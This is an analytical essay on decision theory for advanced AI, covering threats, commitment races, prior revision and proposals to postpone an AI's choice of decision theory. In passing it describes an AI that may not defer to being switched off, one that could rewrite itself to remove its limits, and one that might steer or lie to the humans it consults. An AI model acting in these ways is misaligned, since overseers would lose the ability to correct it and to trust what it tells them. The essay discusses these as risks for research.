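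Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She commits to going straight, then sees the predictor go straight too, which she had thought impossible. She crashes if she is closed-minded, but if she is open-minded, she works out what value of c she should have started with. Macé, Clifton and Kollin give a deliberately simple case in which she would have divided her probability evenly between the two types. She would then have lost 5 on average by always going straight, so she swerves.

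The "crazy" predictor may be rational but have misjudged Alice, or it may have committed to a standard of fairness she has never heard of. An AI that knows only the Nash solution is in Alice's position when it meets an AI that insists on Kalai-Smorodinsky. If the first AI is open-minded, it can recognise that the other is not simply a bully and ask what it would have committed to itself if it had known such standards existed.

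But a normal predictor can exploit this. If it foresees that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors, it will go straight so that she thinks of them. She then loses 1 to a predictor that would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé, Clifton and Kollin show that in general no policy can both be the best under the revised prior and rule out this kind of exploitation. They also define a more cautious agent, which revises its policy only when this wouldn't make it exploitable. But in this game the cautious agent always goes straight and crashes into every crazy predictor. They prefer the agent that is sometimes exploited.

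Kokotajlo doubted that this would help much. A threatener could do something the agent had never imagined, wait for the agent to revise its prior, and then get what it demanded. The reply was that the agent gives in only if conceding would have been the better policy overall, judged before it knew whom it would meet. Learning that this threatener has committed is not enough. A rival can therefore only make the agent aware of things it would have wanted to know from the beginning. Kokotajlo thought it plausible that a prior is harder to manipulate than ordinary beliefs, but expected this to solve only part of the problem.

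In the 100-unit threat case, suppose an AI bound itself to refuse every threat because it assumed that threateners always check first, and it then meets one who committed without checking. If it concludes that it should have expected 20% of threateners to do this, it still refuses. It loses everything this time, but the expected value beforehand was 80 for refusing and 60 for conceding. If it concludes that it should have expected 50%, it concedes. A threatener therefore gains only by pushing the AI's estimate above 40%. If the true figure is 20% but staged displays of recklessness persuade the AI that it is 50%, the AI averages 60 instead of 80. If the true figure is 50%, a closed-minded AI that keeps refusing averages 50 instead of 60.

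Demski gives a broader reason to let an agent revise its prior in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). In one example, an agent's prior assigns a probability of one half to a world run by lizards, who greatly reward agents whose policies would turn down bets like Counterfactual Mugging. An updateless agent on Earth then turns down bets it ought to accept, because its policy would be rewarded in a world that doesn't exist. Similarly, an AI whose early prior contained an equally odd idea about its rivals could keep refusing a fair demand, however much experience it gained.

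He considers, but does not fully endorse, a rule that the agent must eventually take account of every fact. In another of his examples, a predictor returns every week to ask for $100 because of the same past coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay. An ordinary updateless agent pays forever, while an agent that follows the rule eventually stops.

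The same rule could be dangerous for an AI that resists threats. The AI would eventually take into account that a particular threatener had committed, and would then concede. A threatener who foresaw this and could keep the demand open long enough would have a reason to commit. An AI that learns such facts very slowly would be safer from patient threateners, but would also take longer to correct a foolish refusal.

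### What mistaken refusals cost

Let m be the chance that a threatener commits to its threat regardless of the AI's disposition. In the 100-unit case, always refusing beats always conceding only if m is below 40%, and conceding 19% of the time beats it only if m is below about 45%.

If a share b of all threats come too early for self-repair, and self-repair deals with the rest equally well, early refusal gains

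b(100(1 − m) − 60)

per threat on average. With b at 10% and m at 20%, the gain is 2 units. Against it developers have to set the fair demands that the AI refuses by mistake. Suppose each mistake costs the AI 60 units, as refusing a blind threatener does. The last column gives the number of extra mistakes per 100 threats that would cancel the gain.

| b | m | Gain per threat | Mistakes per 100 threats that cancel it |
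|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 4 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 20% | 2 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 30% | 1 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 50% | −1 | None needed |
| 30% | 20% | 6 | 10 |
| 2% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.7 |

In the second row, wrongly refusing one fair demand for every 30 threats cancels the whole benefit. Most AIs will probably receive far more fair demands, such as bills, complaints and ordinary haggling, than threats. If there are ten fair demands for every threat, the AI loses the whole benefit by wrongly refusing one fair demand in 300. It is hard to tell threats from offers even when nobody is trying to deceive the AI, so an error rate that low would be difficult to achieve.

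An AI that repairs itself also refuses new threats, and it too will mistake some fair demands for threats. But it sets its standard later, when it knows more about who makes demands on it and why. The only mistakes that count against early commitment are those that this later knowledge would have prevented. They could be rare if the developers' early standard is good, or if the AI may revise it.

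Conceding some of the time also helps. If the AI concedes 19% of the time, early installation gains about 2.2 units instead of 2, and the AI loses an average of 48.6 units instead of 60 each time it misreads a demand. It can then make about one mistake for every 22 threats before it loses the gain. An SPI that softened the resulting conflicts would help more. If the AI lost only 10 units from a mistaken refusal, it could make one mistake for every 5 threats before it lost the 2-unit gain.

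The value of m may change as more developers install refusal. A threatener who commits blindly loses money on average once fewer than 20% of its targets concede, so widespread refusal should discourage blind extortion. It has much less effect on an AI that insists on 66.7 units because it sincerely believes it is owed them. As extortion declines, such AIs could make up a growing share of the counterparts that commit regardless, and refusing them deters nobody. Kokotajlo wants AIs to resist exploitation, but allows that if enough agents have already committed regardless, an agent that cares only about consequences might find no way of resisting worth the trouble.

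## Postponing the choice

Developers who install a refusal rule early may choose the wrong one, but waiting may leave the AI open to threats that self-repair would not protect it from. Some proposals try to avoid both dangers by postponing the choice, though all of them still require developers to install something early. Developers could keep the first advanced AI too limited to need a better decision theory, let the AI find one through philosophical reasoning, have it defer to humans, or avoid early decisions that would rule out better ones later.

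### A restricted first AI

In the 2018 exchange with Cohen, Yudkowsky advised giving the first advanced AI one limited task that would stop the next AI, built by someone else perhaps three months later, from destroying the world. He thought the first AI could plausibly use causal decision theory (CDT) if it met three conditions. It should think only about things that are reasonably probable and near in space and time. It should not be superintelligent in every field. It should not be free to rewrite itself, because it might then remove the other limits.

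These limits would protect the AI from some exotic threats, but not from a blackmailer in the next city. An AI that never thinks about distant parts of the universe can't reason its way into conceding to something there, and one that ignores very unlikely harms won't make concessions to avoid them, however large they are.

The ban on rewriting also rules out self-repair. In the 100-unit threat case, the restricted AI concedes to every committed threatener, including those who inspect it first, and keeps 60 units. If the restrictions prevent a share s of the threats that an unrestricted AI would face, perhaps because the AI controls little that it could hand over, it averages

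100s + 60(1 − s) = 60 + 40s.

Self-repair averaged 70 when inspectors, thieves, readers of the plans and blind threateners were equally common, so the restricted AI does better if its limits prevent more than 25% of threats. When 70% of rivals were inspectors, self-repair averaged 88, and the limits would have to prevent more than 70% of threats for the restricted AI to do better. A threatener who fails against the AI can also threaten its operators, who may control much more.

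Developers would have to install the limits from the start and know which thoughts to exclude. Yudkowsky therefore wanted them to understand logical decision theory (LDT) even if they built a causal reasoner. He compared them to a programmer who picks a simple sorting method because it is easier to debug. He would trust her more if she also understood the faster method she rejected. His proposal lets developers postpone installing a better decision theory, but they would still have to do the research up front.

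The AI's task could defeat the restrictions. To stop a rival AI from doing damage, it may have to deal with the rival or its developers, who are nearby, likely to exist and able to make threats. The proposal is much more convincing if the AI can do its job without bargaining with anyone.

A restricted AI is also only a temporary arrangement. Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* warns that the people who direct a powerful AI may be tempted to misuse it, as may anyone appointed to oversee them. This is one reason to want a later AI that acts without human command, even if it would be unsafe to build the first one that way. Developers would then have to use the time they had gained to choose the successor's decision theory themselves, because the restricted AI would judge the candidates causally and recommend Son-of-CDT.

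### Leaving decision theory to philosophy

Wei Dai doubts that humans will solve the relevant problems in time, because decision theory has progressed so slowly. Any theory they chose might have a flaw that other agents could exploit, or might lead an AI to cooperate badly or make commitments too slowly. Dai would prefer an AI that can reason competently about philosophy and wants to follow its conclusions. He suggested that the AI use superhuman amounts of computation only for philosophy until its philosophical reasoning recommends otherwise.

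This differs from self-repair in how the AI judges a new decision theory. A causal reasoner looks only at the causal effects of the change, and so makes an exception for old threats. Dai's AI would ask which theory has the best arguments, as a human philosopher does. If it chose LDT, it would refuse old threats too.

Developers would have to give an AI both the philosophical ability and the willingness to act on it. Someone asked Dai how to encode "doing philosophy" so that people could trust the process after losing control of it. He answered that nobody was close to understanding philosophy well enough to do this. He made an exception for indirect methods that pass the problem to simulated humans, such as predicting what people would conclude given plenty of time and resources.

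Yudkowsky had objected to plans of this kind in 2012. He thought programmers could not reliably know that a computation would give the right answer to a philosophical question they couldn't solve themselves. In his view, people are stuck on such questions because they don't know what procedure would answer them, not because the human mind has too little computing power. He thought that if they knew the procedure, they could probably find the answer with relatively little computing power. He compared the plan to a program that supposedly needs a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem of free will.

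Dai asked how likely it was that one procedure could solve every philosophical problem. If none could, he didn't see how people could solve enough of them before someone built a dangerous AI, since each advance revealed more problems and nobody could verify that it was an advance. Yudkowsky thought such a procedure was very unlikely, but he expected the solutions to be simpler than the problems made them look. He added that one procedure had worked for empirical questions, which people might not have expected before science. Dai later argued for the opposite of Yudkowsky's position.

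Yudkowsky's objection is strong against a program that someone has to write without knowing what it should do. It is weaker against an AI that learns philosophical skill from human writing, as students do without seeing a complete procedure. But developers would still have to decide whether to trust the AI's conclusions about which decision theory to follow, and they have no known correct answer to check them against. Dai's complaint that nobody can verify progress is therefore also an objection to his own proposal.

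Dai is more worried about subtle philosophical mistakes, such as simulating another agent for too long, than about an AI choosing CDT or Son-of-CDT. Suppose the AI has to agree with a counterpart on how to split $10, and simulates the counterpart until it learns the minimum the counterpart will accept. If that minimum is $9, the AI settles for $1. A counterpart that foresees the simulation therefore has a reason to commit to refusing anything less than $9. If it expected the AI to stop simulating before learning the minimum, it would not have this reason, because the commitment would not change the AI's offer and could prevent a deal.

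Having the AI do philosophy first would help, because it would not yet be simulating its counterparts in detail. But it can hardly study bargaining without thinking about how others bargain, and it may not notice when it has moved from a general argument to predicting what a particular rival will do.

Threats may also arrive before the AI has made its choice. If it still reasons causally, it concedes, and threateners who expect it to resist more firmly later have a reason to commit quickly. Developers could tell it to refuse all threats in the meantime, but that would install a refusal rule early, with the same risk of mistaken refusals while the rule lasted.

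An AI that can revise its decision theory by philosophical reasoning might also revise its goals. One contributor to an online discussion noticed that the two tendencies seem to go together in the minds people can observe or clearly reason about. Humans do both to some extent, while animals, today's narrow AIs and an idealised expected-utility maximiser do neither. If a general philosophical ability explains this, developers could not easily give an AI one tendency without the other.

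### Deferring to humans

In the debate about whether decision theories converge, the participant who compared them to values also suggested that AIs could be "decision-theoretically corrigible". Such an AI would try to avoid acts that rely on decision theories humans might reject on reflection, and would help humans solve their problems in decision theory. The participant had no opinion on whether this was more promising than making an AI corrigible about its values.

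The AI would have to recognise when its choice depends on a disputed decision theory. Many choices don't, but CDT and LDT disagree about how to respond once a threatener has committed. Doing nothing then amounts to refusing, so the AI has no neutral option, and developers have to decide in advance what it should do if humans don't answer in time. The researcher in Counterfactual Blackmail allowed a day, but a threatener who wanted to prevent consultation could allow only a minute.

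Even when humans can answer in time, consulting them may not deter threats. The threatener has to predict the humans instead of the AI. If the humans approve payment half the time, the threatener in the 100-unit case expects to gain 15 by committing, the same as against an AI that concedes half the time. To deter threats, the people the AI consults would need a commitment-resistant disposition of their own, or a firm policy that rivals know about.

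Developers may also face pressure to stop requiring their AIs to consult humans. *Automating supervision of AI delegates* describes the argument that autonomy will bring economic or political advantages, especially in a race to build advanced AI. Once an AI makes better strategic decisions than humans, having to wait for their approval will slow it down. A developer could lose business to a competitor whose AI answers immediately, even if that AI handles threats badly.

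Another danger is that an AI with a duty to help humans could use that help to persuade them of the decision theory it favours. One advocate of corrigibility imagines asking an AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it admits that it wants to change his beliefs in a way he hasn't endorsed, he can correct it and it will be more careful in future, though he acknowledges that it could lie. The problem may be worse for decision theory than for most subjects because people have no independent way to check the AI's conclusion.

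An AI's willingness to defer may also depend on how it makes decisions. In the Off-Switch Game, a simple model published by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2017, an AI always chooses to let a human decide whether to switch it off. But this result assumes that the AI maximises expected utility, is certain that it will revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and has perfect access to people's actual preferences. Without these assumptions, the AI may not defer, so developers who leave an AI's decision theory open can't assume that it will.

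DiGiovanni suggests a more modest version in the comments on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. Developers would instruct AIs to be cautious about hard problems in decision theory, especially where an AI may think it has to act without consulting anyone. The people the AIs consult would also have to know enough about these problems to give useful answers. DiGiovanni admits that this may sound obvious, but doesn't assume that developers will do it.

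### Preserving options

In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk asks even less of developers, only that they avoid decisions that would prevent AIs from using safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) later, where doing so would sacrifice little. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without any special effort, but worries that hasty commitments by early AIs or humans could make this impossible. Asking developers to keep the option open is less controversial than asking them to use SPIs now.

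The agenda's main example is the ban on an AI changing its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could give approval, the ban would stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni thinks an exception that let the AI adopt surrogate goals when it cannot check with humans would add little risk of the AI acquiring bad goals.

But the exception may apply too late. An AI arguably has to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes other bargaining commitments, and an AI whose rivals have already fought a war has probably made some. Developers could instead approve a particular surrogate goal in advance, for the AI to use as soon as it starts to bargain. This would solve the timing problem, but they would have to choose the goal early.

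Postponement can itself also close off options. DiGiovanni points out that SPIs may be harder to arrange when one party commits before the other. If so, an AI that waits while its rival commits could lose the chance of an SPI.

Keeping the option of retreating from a demand may also put an AI at a disadvantage. In another of the agenda's examples, two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. Because neither can immediately check what the other has done, both may bind their successors before they discover that the demands conflict. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the other has made an incompatible commitment. But each may fear that a rival would exploit this promise by demanding more, and so make its demand unconditional.

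An SPI leaves both sides' demands unchanged, so an AI that keeps open the option of adopting one gives its rivals less to exploit than an AI that keeps open the option of backing down. This assumes that the prospect of a milder conflict doesn't change what either side demands.

The Center hopes to collect examples of how developers could accidentally rule out SPIs, and turn them into a short checklist for AIs and the people who supervise them. A checklist would suit the ban on value changes, which needs only one extra clause, but would do much less about competitive pressure to commit early. According to the agenda, most of the risk may come from such pressure, or from mistakes that people and AIs would avoid if they knew more about SPIs. If such mistakes are the main source, developers could put good explanations of SPIs in the training data. DiGiovanni warns that attempts to stop models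 from ruling out SPIs could have large and harmful side effects, so the Center's tests focus on clear mistakes rather than on changing how models bargain in general.

### What developers can leave to later AIs

A commenter on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* asked why developers couldn't leave most of these problems to the AIs. The problems look like technical ones in decision theory and bargaining, which a superintelligence should be good at solving. It would have strong reasons to solve them and would know much more about its rivals than anyone does now.

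DiGiovanni replied that people can safely defer some of this work, but less than the commenter suggested, because an AI may face high-stakes bargaining long before it is superintelligent. An AI that is good at other problems may still be bad at commitment races, which are subtle and unlike most of what it will have practised. DiGiovanni thought it complacent to assume that early AIs would handle these races better than human specialists. This argument may weaken as models improve. The 2026 agenda reports that current models reason poorly about SPIs but already help with some conceptual tasks, and may soon help with many more.

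Developers could also make bad decisions before any AI is able to correct them. DiGiovanni gives the example of training an AI to use Yudkowsky's graded refusal with no other safeguard, even though a counterpart may respond with its own rule against yielding. Developers who understood this risk would know not to rely on graded refusal alone, and would be more cautious about deploying even an AI that sincerely tries to do what they want.

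The argument about credibility is probably the most relevant to committed threats. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* doubts that an agent can easily wait for a threat and then do what a wiser version of its earlier self would have wanted, which some people think makes early commitment unnecessary. In the vast majority of situations, an agent does well by responding to everything it has learned, so it would have to overcome a strong habit when the threat arrives, and its rivals may not believe that it will. In the 100-unit case, an AI that works out the right policy on the day of the threat still loses everything if the threatener expected it to concede. DiGiovanni thinks that people may need a head start on making cooperative commitments credible, but is unsure how much this matters.

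DiGiovanni also doubts that decision theory has a single right answer on which AIs will converge. In 2025 DiGiovanni extended this point to other parts of philosophy, and listed topics on which aligned AIs should have reasonable views before they do anything irreversible. Views on these topics affect what counts as a catastrophic mistake, but nobody can clearly verify which views are correct. Besides decision theory, the list includes:

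- how to judge philosophical arguments
- what makes beliefs rational
- what kinds of things are fundamentally real
- how to allow for possibilities one has never thought of
- how an agent with limited computing power should reason
- what an agent can infer from the fact that it exists and observes what it does
- what to do when unsure which of these standards to accept

An imaginary conversation between two copies of an aligned AI illustrates the difficulty. They are considering whether to cooperate with superintelligences in other universes, and one estimates a 0.213 chance that certain distant minds reason as it does. The other asks why it trusts the principles behind this number, and it says they have worked well before. The other replies that principles can't simply "work", since they are the standards for deciding what works. They consider asking more copies of themselves, but they are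 already doing that. Finally they consult what their developers thought in 2030 and try to idealise those views, but they don't know what idealising them would mean.

As with decision theory, further thinking won't necessarily correct a bad starting point. DiGiovanni concludes that the first AIs that people defer to need to start with suitable attitudes toward these topics. An AI could lack those attitudes even if it is harmless and excellent at problems with checkable answers.

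Giving the questions to a large population of simulated humans might help, but the results could depend on which humans are simulated. Competition could also favour philosophical views for reasons unrelated to their merits. DiGiovanni does not say how much of this work people should finish before handing over to AIs, and some of it may be impossible to finish in time.

Even an AI that promises to become wiser before deciding must define wisdom early. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an AI commits itself to do whatever a maximally wise version of its earlier self would have wanted. It defines that version as one that shares the earlier self's ideas about which possibilities exist and how to assign them starting probabilities. Later the AI stops believing that it should use starting probabilities, but its commitment still binds it to do so. A looser definition would let the AI correct this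 mistake, but would also make it easier for a threatener to argue that a wiser AI would have given in.
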